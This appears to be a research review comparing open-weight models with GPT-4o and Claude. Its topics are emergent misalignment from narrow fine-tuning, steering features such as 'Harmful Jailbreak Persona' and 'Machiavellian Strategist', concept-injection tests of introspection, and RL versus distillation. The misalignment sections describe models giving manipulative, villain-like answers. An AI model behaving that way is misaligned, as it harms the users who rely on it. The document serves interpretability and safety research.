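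This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, since the toxic persona feature rose in GPT-4o models trained on code as well as in those trained on advice. But the methods differ, and an average difference between misaligned and aligned answers mixes many features, including differences in topic and style. If two such directions each had a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the same persona feature and had nothing else in common, their similarity to each other would be only 0.16. Two directions can therefore share a feature and still have a low cosine similarity. The rise to 15.28 percent is harder to reconcile with a shared feature, although it comes from a single model that was not very misaligned to begin with. OpenAI also found that its code-trained model differed more from the others than they did from one another, both in its behaviour and in which misalignment features were active.

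### Four open models from three developers

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues came closest to repeating OpenAI's analysis on open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers, and separately on good answers in the same domains. Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers from the models trained on harmful answers were misaligned, compared with less than half a percent from those trained on good answers.

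The team used existing SAEs to compare the two versions of each model and found that only 7 to 27 percent of the features changed. This range covers changes under either kind of fine-tuning, good or bad, so it doesn't measure how much of a model is involved in misalignment. It also can't be compared with the 1,000 features that Wang and colleagues examined in GPT-4o, about 0.05 percent of the total, because they chose that cutoff and did not count how many features had changed.

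In all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. But of the 200 features that changed most in each direction, the majority had no obvious connection with alignment.

Vetter and colleagues then chose 25 to 39 promising features per model and steered with them. A fifth of these induced misalignment:

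| Model | Features that worked | Strongest feature | Misaligned when steered | Misaligned when fine-tuned (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | "Prescriptive Gender Morality" | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | "Propagandistic Praise" | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | "Machiavellian Strategist" | 16.3% | 26.7% |

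The four models came from four separate pretraining runs by three developers (Google made both Gemmas). Their agreement therefore can't be explained by a shared checkpoint, which makes it much better evidence about language models in general than agreement among another set of Qwen fine-tunes would be. But the effective number of proxies is at most four and may be lower, because the Gemmas may share data and methods, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all the fine-tuning answers. The same team also ran the same procedure on every model, so a flaw in the procedure could have produced the same result four times.

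The team's choice of features is a possible flaw. Following OpenAI's study, they gave priority to features whose descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation or sarcasm, so it is unsurprising that the successful ones fit those descriptions. They partly addressed this by steering with 50 features picked at random from those that had changed most in each of three models. Each random feature's highest rate of coherent misalignment averaged 0.2 percent or less, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen features. Descriptions therefore do help to identify features that cause misalignment, although the test can't show how many effective features the team passed over.

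### Where the open and closed findings agree

Studies of open models disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and found that severity rose with size. Vetter and colleagues induced it in all four of their much smaller models. Part of the disagreement may come from how misalignment was measured. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared 8 open models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that differences in data, models and training make studies hard to compare. A similar rate in GPT-4o and an open model would therefore be weak evidence that the two had changed in the same way.

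With that caution, the findings can be set side by side:

| Finding | GPT-4o | Open models | Level of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bad advice causes broad misalignment | In every advice domain tested | In all four models of Vetter and colleagues, but consistently in only 2 of 12 for Schreiber and Goldstein | Outputs, in part |
| Adding one feature causes misalignment | Yes | Yes, at rates from 16 to 62 percent | Causal effects |
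| Strengthening assistant-like features reduces it | Yes | Yes | Causal effects |
| What the features represent | Toxic characters, sarcasm | Jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay | Internal representations, but only as described in words |
| Code and advice share a feature or direction | Yes | Not in Olmo | None, though the methods differ |

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that several of the features that steer a misaligned GPT-4o back towards good behaviour were assistant-like, concerning answering questions or giving advice. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature in Llama for statements about the assistant's role, misalignment after the medical training fell from 22.9 to 1.7 percent.

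The features agree less in meaning than the table suggests. A feature's number means nothing outside its own SAE, so nobody can check whether GPT-4o's toxic persona and Gemma 3's "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" are the same feature. Vetter and colleagues call them similar because both are active on jailbreaks that give the model a new personality, and because steering with either makes the model talk like a villain. The strongest features in the other three models have different descriptions. The shared categories are also broad, so the features within them can vary considerably.

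The position in the network also matches, but this is weak evidence of agreement. Steering worked best near the middle of the open models, and OpenAI's SAE was in the middle layer of GPT-4o. But OpenAI trained no SAE on any other layer for this study, and the SAEs for the open models covered only two or three layers of each model.

Less expectedly, the two studies also agree that training on human-written text produced little misalignment in models that stayed coherent. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code and answers, including bad ones. The models gave misaligned answers only when they also became incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. Vetter and colleagues trained on human-written web documents about villains and domination, which strongly activated the misalignment features. At most 4.6 percent of the resulting answers were misaligned, in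 a model that was incoherent 32 percent of the time. When they trained on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4 percent with less than 10 percent incoherence. The two teams used quite different material, so a shared quirk of the data probably does not explain the agreement. It is unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style makes the difference.

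Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, they found that misbehaviour after fine-tuning was worst on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from the training data and misbehaviour. Models that they had only told to be evil showed no such pattern on average, but the correlations ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma 3, and Olmo's was almost the same as after fine-tuning (−0.65). Their evidence shows that a persona's effect depends on the question, which is compatible with OpenAI's findings. It counts only against the stronger claim that fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil character.

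### What the open results could have predicted

The fairest test uses Soligo and colleagues' 2025 paper, because Wang and colleagues describe it as concurrent with their own. A researcher who had read only the open-weight paper could have correctly predicted that GPT-4o would contain a direction that causes misalignment when added and reduces it when removed, and that this direction would work across several training datasets.

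The predictions were also fairly safe, because earlier work had already found single directions that controlled refusal and sentiment in language models, and one study had reproduced the effect of a fine-tune with a single steering vector. If the researcher would have given a prediction a probability of 0.8 before seeing any result on Qwen, the proxies could raise that probability by at most 0.2. The open paper would not have led her to expect a toxic character, because a difference between two averages does not show what the direction represents. She might also have expected one direction to be enough, but OpenAI found ten features with distinguishable effects. Soligo and colleagues had warned that the full representation could be more complex.

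With the 2026 results as well, the researcher could have predicted the general content of the features and the protective role of assistant-like ones. But by then OpenAI had published its answer, and Vetter and colleagues had borrowed its method and its idea of what to look for. Their study is good evidence that a finding in GPT-4o extends to open models, but she needs to infer in the other direction, from open models to GPT-4o. Some evidence does predate OpenAI's publication. In May 2025, another team ran a search that found three of the four effective Llama features and one of the five in Qwen, but dropped it after learning of OpenAI's similar work.

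Even with all four open models, a researcher could not have inferred some properties of GPT-4o. The open models' strongest features had four different descriptions and produced misalignment at rates from 16 to 62 percent, so they gave no basis for predicting GPT-4o's strongest feature or the size of its effect. The Olmo results would have misled her about code unless she had suspected that the averaging was to blame. She would also have needed to know how OpenAI fine-tunes its models. Nadaf cites a 2026 study in which Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. The persona emerged when they used LoRA but not when they updated all the weights.

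Hindsight affects the choice of proxies too. Researchers already knew that GPT-4o showed emergent misalignment when work on open models began, and teams looked for models and datasets that reproduced it. Someone choosing one of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models at random would usually have picked one that did not show it consistently, and might have concluded that GPT-4o wouldn't either.

Predicting something about the target model before anyone checks it would avoid these problems, and the results from open models already provide such a prediction. If Li and colleagues are right, GPT-4o's misbehaviour after fine-tuning should be worst on the questions that the original GPT-4o represents as closest to the training data. They found this pattern in six open models, four of them from the Qwen family. OpenAI could test the prediction because it has access to GPT-4o's activations.

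## Introspection: a finding in Claude repeated in open models

Work on emergent misalignment in open models and inside GPT-4o happened at about the same time. Introspection, a model's ability to describe its own internal states, was reported first in Claude, by Anthropic in October 2025, and other researchers then looked for it in open models. The researcher infers in the opposite direction, from open models to a closed one, but she can use this case to check which proxies would have led her to the right answer about Claude.

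### Concept injection in Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a technique called concept injection. To get a steering vector for a concept such as bread, he recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the vector to Claude's activations at one layer, at various strengths.

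The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's network, then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept, and a model that had already mentioned it could infer the injection from its own text.

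Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. They produced no false positives in 100 trials without an injection.

Lindsey also tested pretrained base models and "helpful-only" versions of Claude. The helpful-only versions share their base models with the production versions but had different post-training (the training that follows pretraining), intended to minimize refusals. No base model identified injected concepts more often than it gave false alarms, and some helpful-only versions gave many false alarms. Models with the same base can therefore differ a lot in this ability.

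### A signal in Qwen that sampled answers miss

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model. They injected a steering vector only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about the injection, so any evidence of the injection had to come from what the model had stored about that exchange. They also measured the probability of "yes" instead of sampling answers.

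With a plain question, the injection raised that probability from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The team would have needed to sample roughly 40,000 answers with the injection and as many without it to distinguish these rates reliably. But when the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent.

The team then used the logit lens, which decodes an earlier layer's output as if it came from the last layer. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100 percent, then fell sharply in the final two or three layers. The model could therefore carry a strong signal for "yes" and still answer "no".

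The prompt also affected the models differently. The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy with and without an injection, for which chance is 50 percent. With the plain question, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 50.1 percent and Llama-3.3-70B scored 75.2 percent. With the explanatory document, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose to 69.6 percent and Llama-3.3-70B fell to 37.9 percent. A researcher who used only one of these prompts would have found the ability in only one of these two models, and which one would have depended on the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6 percent with the document.

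### Two verdicts on Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is the largest openly available Llama model, which makes it a natural proxy for a large commercial model. A LessWrong post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports no successes in 400 trials under Lindsey's criteria and no false alarms in 80 controls. With weak injections, the model's text stayed coherent but the concept did not appear in it. Strong injections made the model name the concept, but in nonsensical text. The author tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training at the scale of its largest models.

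*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a positive result from the same model. With concepts injected at layer 30, the model reported a detection in 31.7 percent of usable answers and named the right concept in 12.9 percent. It gave no false alarms in 50 controls. In Qwen3-235B, the highest detection rate was 53.9 percent, also at layer 30, with no false alarms in 30 controls.

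The choice of layer probably explains much of the disagreement. The LessWrong author followed Lindsey in targeting a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, layer 84 of 126, and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald found that detection was lowest at layer 70, at 4.3 percent, and that at layer 80 the model named the right concept in only 0.7 percent of usable answers. At that rate, 400 usable answers would contain fewer than three successes. Their best layer was only about a quarter of the way through. The null result may therefore come from assuming that layers at the same relative depth in Llama and Claude do the same thing, which Trott's results on attention heads had already made doubtful.

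The LessWrong author also used two concepts and a compressed version of the model, whereas Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts. The null result is too narrow to show that Llama lacks the ability. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their percentages and did not require the model to claim a detection before naming the concept, so their 12.9 percent isn't directly comparable with Claude's 20 percent.

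### After training for the task

Researchers can also train a model to report injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rivera and Africa did this with light fine-tuning. On concepts absent from training, detection reached 95.5 percent and correct identification 71.2 percent, with no false alarms.

These rates show that a model can learn to make such reports, not that it makes them without training. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain state" that changed a model's behaviour and remained readable from its activations. Before they trained the model to name the state, no form of questioning produced more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model named the state without error.

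A trained model is also useful for checking a test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used one as a known positive to confirm that its procedure would detect the ability if it was there. Without this check, a null result in a proxy could mean either that the proxy lacks the ability or that the test is too insensitive to detect it.

The main results look inconsistent until the criteria are set beside them:

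| Model | What was measured | With injection | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Lindsey's full criteria | About 20% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | Probability of "yes" | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | Probability of "yes" | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, LessWrong post | Lindsey's full criteria | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald | "Yes" among usable answers, best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
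| Models trained by Rivera and Africa | Detection on new concepts | 95.5% | 0% |

### Which stage of training produces the ability

Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, compared models at different stages of training, starting with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B. The base model claimed a detection in about 40 percent of trials with an injection and 42.3 percent without one, so its answers did not indicate whether anything had been injected. The instruction-tuned model gave no false alarms, and at one of the injection strengths used on the base model, it detected 39 percent of injections. At that strength, the main effect of post-training was to stop the model from claiming detections when nothing had been injected.

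To locate the change more precisely, the team tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The base model and the one trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both gave many false alarms and could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. The checkpoint trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) was the first that could. In DPO, a model sees two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and learns to make the better answer more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning came after DPO, so it cannot have first produced the ability in OLMo.

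A sequence of checkpoints alone doesn't show what it was about DPO that mattered, since the data changed too. The team therefore started again from the SFT checkpoint and trained copies on 5,000 preference pairs in different ways. The score is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate:

| Training after SFT | Score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO by OLMo's developers | +9.8 |
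| DPO repeated by the team | +14.4 |
| Another method that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| Imitation of the better answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Contrasting the better answers with the worse ones produced the ability, but imitating the better ones did not. DPO applied directly to the base model also worked, with a score of +8.4. The ability still appeared when the team removed any one type of data, so no particular subject matter was necessary. This is good evidence that contrastive preference training can produce the ability, at least in OLMo. The team reproduced the main effect in Gemma's base model.

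A researcher who had used a base model as her proxy would have wrongly concluded that Claude lacked the ability, though Claude's own base models did fail in the same way. A proxy trained only by SFT, such as the distilled siblings in the Qwen2.5-32B family, might also have misled her. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the RL-only model, had no preference training either. The OLMo comparison can't show whether RL alone would produce the ability, because OLMo's RL came after DPO. If RL alone would not, the base model, the distilled sibling and the RL-only model could all lack the ability, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that Claude lacks it too.

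Post-training also seems to suppress some of the ability it creates. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Two proxies might therefore report injections at different rates because their developers trained them to refuse differently.

Even within OLMo, the result depends on the criterion for success. The official DPO checkpoint both detected and correctly named the concept on only 3.5 percent of injection trials. A small study using Lindsey's full criteria could easily have missed an ability that is clear from the difference between detections and false alarms.

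### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something unusual has happened but not which concept was injected. When Qwen3-235B claimed a detection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. If detecting an injection gave the models access to its content, their wrong guesses should have been related to the right answers.

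The timing of Qwen's guesses supports the same conclusion. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its answer, and correct ones after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, detection barely changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the later layers. This suggests that continued steering pushes the model towards the right word after it has already answered "yes".

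Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B retains information about which concept was injected. They removed the steering, gave the model a shuffled list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected concept. Under the best prompt, the internal readout carried 1.66 bits of information about the answer, out of a possible 3.17. The readout identified "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of steering persist. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that it does not establish that the model recognizes those effects.

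Claude, Qwen and Llama all wrongly guess "apple", but this agreement doesn't show that they detect injections in the same way. Lindsey found that "apple" was one of the two most common false alarms from the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4. Lederman and Mahowald leave the cause of the agreement open. When they asked for a noun, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 35 percent and Llama gave it less than 0.01 percent, so the same wrong guess may have different causes in the two models.

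### Whether injection just makes "yes" more likely

Injecting a vector might make any model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting concepts while asking Claude unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. A LessWrong post, *Introspection or entropy?*, objects that counting answers can miss a large shift in the log-odds of "yes". A rise from −10 to −6 increases the probability from 0.005 to 0.25 percent, which almost nobody would notice, but an equal rise from −4 to 0 increases it from 1.8 to 50 percent.

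The post compares log-odds in 14 open models instead. On average, injection shifted the answers to questions about injected thoughts no more than the answers to factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The models differed widely, with a greater shift for the introspective question in some and for the factual one in others. In a second test, the model had to say whether a named concept had been injected. In every model, injecting that concept raised the log-odds of "yes" no more than injecting a different one.

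Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replied in the comments that the post's experiments kept steering the model while it responded, whereas theirs had removed the vector by then. Lederman and Mahowald's results also count against a general bias toward "yes" in the two largest models. In both, injection lowered the odds of "yes" on simple factual questions. On questions about injections, however, it raised those odds in the middle layers, even when the model went on to answer "no". But Qwen3-235B was suggestible. At one setting where it detected injections well, it also claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands.

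Model size may explain some of the disagreement. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general bias confounded the yes-or-no test in small open models, but says this may not happen in a model as large as Claude Opus 4. A test can also avoid the problem by not asking yes-or-no questions. A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one, and reports that accuracy rises with model size.

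### What counts as detecting an injection

In May 2026, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel questioned in *Can LLMs Introspect?* what a correct "yes" shows even when there is no such bias. In Lindsey's design, only an injection makes a trial unusual, so a model that merely detects that something is odd will score as well as one that monitors its own activations.

To separate these possibilities, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both passed the original test, with few false alarms. When the only possible answers were injection or no injection, both models often classified the gaslight trials as injections. When they could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they still failed to distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. Gemma 3 27B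 largely passed the original test but also failed the new one.

Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test is not evidence of introspection in a strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own states as such. They do not claim that models lack this ability, and they say that even success on the new test would not prove that a model has it. A program could reliably report injections by answering "yes" whenever the size of an activation exceeded a threshold, without representing anything about itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they claim only that Qwen can report interventions, and they have not tested whether it can distinguish them from changes to the prompt.

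Macar and colleagues' work on Gemma rules out at least the simplest mechanism, in which detection depends on a single direction that makes the model more likely to answer "yes". Under that mechanism, at most one of two opposite vectors should trigger detection. They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two concept vectors and, separately, its opposite. Both triggered detection in 23.3 percent of pairs.

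They traced the behaviour to two groups of features. The first group, soon after the injected layer, responds to disturbances in many directions. It suppresses the second group, features in later layers called gates, which otherwise make the model answer "no". Removing the injection's effect on the top gates cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. The strongest gate responded much more weakly to injection in the base model, which fits the comparison of checkpoints. This circuit is more elaborate than a bias towards "yes", but it could still be a general anomaly detector, as Singh and colleagues suspect. Checking whether gaslight prompts suppress the same gates would test this directly.

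The gate circuit was also found in only one model, Gemma. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider it a plausible counterpart to the loss of signal in Qwen's last layers, but they have not looked for the same features there. Lindsey did not identify a mechanism in Claude and thinks that several could explain his results, including shallow and narrowly specialized ones. Claude, Gemma, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B can all report injections without false alarms under some conditions, but this agreement in outputs does not show that Claude has Gemma's gates. In the comments on the Llama null result, its author suggested that the decisive experiment would be to repeat the test of matching and mismatched concepts on Claude, and added that "only someone at Anthropic could run it".

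## What each pattern of agreement and disagreement indicates

Whether a model could report injected concepts depended largely on which stages of training it had received, so disagreement between proxies can show what a stage did. Three proxies from one base give eight patterns, because a result can be present or absent in each proxy. The table assumes that the RL-trained proxy, like Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, had no teacher. Each experiment follows Schupbach's rule, in that the leading explanation and its main rival predict different outcomes for it.

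| Base | Distilled | RL-trained | Leading explanation | Main rival | Experiment that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | Inheritance from pretraining | An artefact of the common method | Repeat the analysis with random directions or shuffled labels, which only an artefact would survive |
| Absent | Present | Present | Either kind of reasoning training produces it | Reasoning models merely write longer outputs | Run all three models over the same texts, cut to the same length |
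| Absent | Present | Absent | Imitation of the teacher | The distilled model had more training | Distil from a teacher that lacks it, using as many examples |
| Absent | Absent | Present | An effect of the reward | RL amplified something too weak to detect in the base | Repeat the test on the base with many more samples |
| Present | Present | Absent | RL removed it | It moved to a layer the test didn't cover | Test every layer of the RL-trained model |
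| Present | Absent | Present | Imitation overwrote it | It is intact, but the teacher's style rarely calls on it | Make the distilled model continue text by the RL-trained model |
| Present | Absent | Absent | Both kinds of training removed it | The test suits only the way base models write | Give all three the same plain text, without chat formatting |
| Absent | Absent | Absent | Models of this kind lack it | The test can't detect it | Train the mechanism into one model and check that the test finds it |

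The pattern can depend on whether researchers examine models' internal representations or their outputs. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In every model, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether a statement was true, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected their answers. For those models, researchers would find the result in the representations both before and after post-training, but in the outputs only after it.

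When only the base model lacks a result, longer outputs from the other models are a serious alternative explanation. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 RL-trained models with the reasoning models they were trained from. Under limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82 percent of the change in scores came from how often a model finished its answer within the limit. On the problems where RL had helped most at the lower limit, the starting models scored 44 percent and the RL-trained models 68 percent. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80 percent. Researchers should also count backtracks per thousand tokens, since longer solutions have more room for them.

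Response length can itself result from a few token choices. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested several explanations on one pair of models. RL had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model did, recovered 35 percent of that gain. Using the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent and nearly doubled the length of the base model's responses. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the replacements later in the response, so backtracking may help only at the right moment.

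### Why absence is weaker evidence

As an invented example, suppose a test is positive for 60 percent of the models that have a mechanism and 5 percent of those that don't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.05 = 12 in favour of the mechanism, while a negative result has a ratio of only 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, against it.

Such a test also produces disagreement where none exists. If all three proxies had the mechanism and the test missed it independently in each, the results would be mixed with probability

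$$1-0.6^3-0.4^3=0.72.$$

The researcher would then usually be looking for a difference in training to explain an error of measurement.

Sensitivity can also change with training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that in the OLMo-3 family, probes for the truth of statements made fewer errors on the post-trained models than on the base model, whatever the number of labelled examples. A team that counted a property as present only if the probe's error rate was below a set maximum could therefore find it in every model except the base, even though the base represents it too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 SAE features whose scores for involvement in reasoning were indistinguishable from zero early in RL and positive by the end. It concludes that RL appears to have built these behaviours from scratch, but the early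 scores may have been small rather than zero.

A test at the wrong layer can miss a change. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE per layer on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and all its RL checkpoints together, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout training. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27.

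They also showed that the amount of training matters. A short run of RL mainly taught the model to present its answers in the required format, and accuracy improved much less when they scored answers regardless of format. When they restarted training from this apparent plateau for 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. Someone who examined only the early model would have seen little sign that RL improved reasoning.

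Model size can also reverse a comparison. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found that RL generalized better than imitation on some kinds of causal question in models with at least 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, RL did worse than imitation, and the models failed to reason both before and after RL. The absence of an effect in a small proxy is therefore weak evidence that a large target lacks it.

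### Three models compared by pass@k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, held the base fixed. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two of its descendants: Oat-Zero, which another team had trained by RL, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

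$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1 percent and its pass@256 is 92 percent. Pass@$k$ therefore measures reliability at small $k$ and, at large $k$, whether the model can solve the problem at all.

The RL-trained model did better than the base model when each had only a few attempts, but the base model overtook it as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. The distilled model stayed well above the base model throughout. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas distillation had introduced new patterns of reasoning.

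The curves can cross if RL makes the model better at some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent, and RL raises A to 90 percent but lowers B to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 percent, while the average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent.

Lucky guesses could also have raised the base model's score at large $k$, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to some of the hardest questions. For 24 of the 25 grade-school problems they checked, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to solutions written by an RL-trained model, although they tested this on only two problems.

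Only the distilled model solves problems beyond the base's reach, and in the table that pattern suggests imitation of the teacher. Unequal training is a rival explanation that is hard to dismiss here, because the distilled model learned from a large set of solutions by the much stronger R1, whereas RL only rewarded the other model's own attempts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that imitation would extend a model's abilities if the teacher were no stronger than the student. In addition, Wu and colleagues found that the same base could complete many MATH-500 problems word for word. Memorized solutions could raise its pass@k at large $k$, and reading the solutions would not reveal the memorization, because a memorized solution can be valid.

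### What later work disputes

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained the same base model and argued that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that RL teaches nothing new. In their training, the model made eight attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeded, the model's estimated success rate on that problem was 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

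During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. A few of the gains could be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time. The team's intervention is better evidence, because training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base's on two difficult benchmarks.

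That result still doesn't require a new mechanism. Because no attempt succeeded, the training could only make wrong solutions less likely, which may have made correct ones that the base model rarely produced more likely. The method the team developed from this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, it gained at most 0.4 points over the base model.

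*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model could solve new problems using old skills. If a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time, it succeeds in about 0.1 percent of attempts and will probably fail 256 times in a row. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem in about 35 percent of attempts without having learned any new kind of step. The ability is new as measured by pass@k, but a researcher studying mechanisms would call it inherited.

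Yang's results are closer to those of Yue and colleagues. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the RL-trained models' scores, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL-trained model solved, just 3.5 percent still counted as such after Yang resampled the models or read the solutions. But most of the RL-trained models started from distilled models, which may have had less left to gain from RL.

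Others report larger effects. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 project which argued that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve problems that its base model failed even with extensive sampling. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the current consensus is that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. The finding that RL mostly improves reliability has held up well, but the 2025 claim that RL cannot take a model beyond its base model's abilities now looks too strong.

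### RL on top of a distilled model

Models trained separately from the same base model differ in much more than the training method, so a cleaner design compares a distilled model with the same model after RL. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for two sizes of model, measuring each model's calibration error, which is the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

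| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME calibration error | Factual questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | general instruction training | 11.3% | 0.76 | 1,136 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | imitation | 46.7% | 0.34 | 102 |
| DeepCoder-14B | the same, then RL on code | 57.7% | 0.22 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | general instruction training | 9.7% | 0.75 | 2,492 |
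| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitation | 65.7% | 0.24 | 76 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | the same, then RL on mathematics | 51.3% | 0.18 | 63 |

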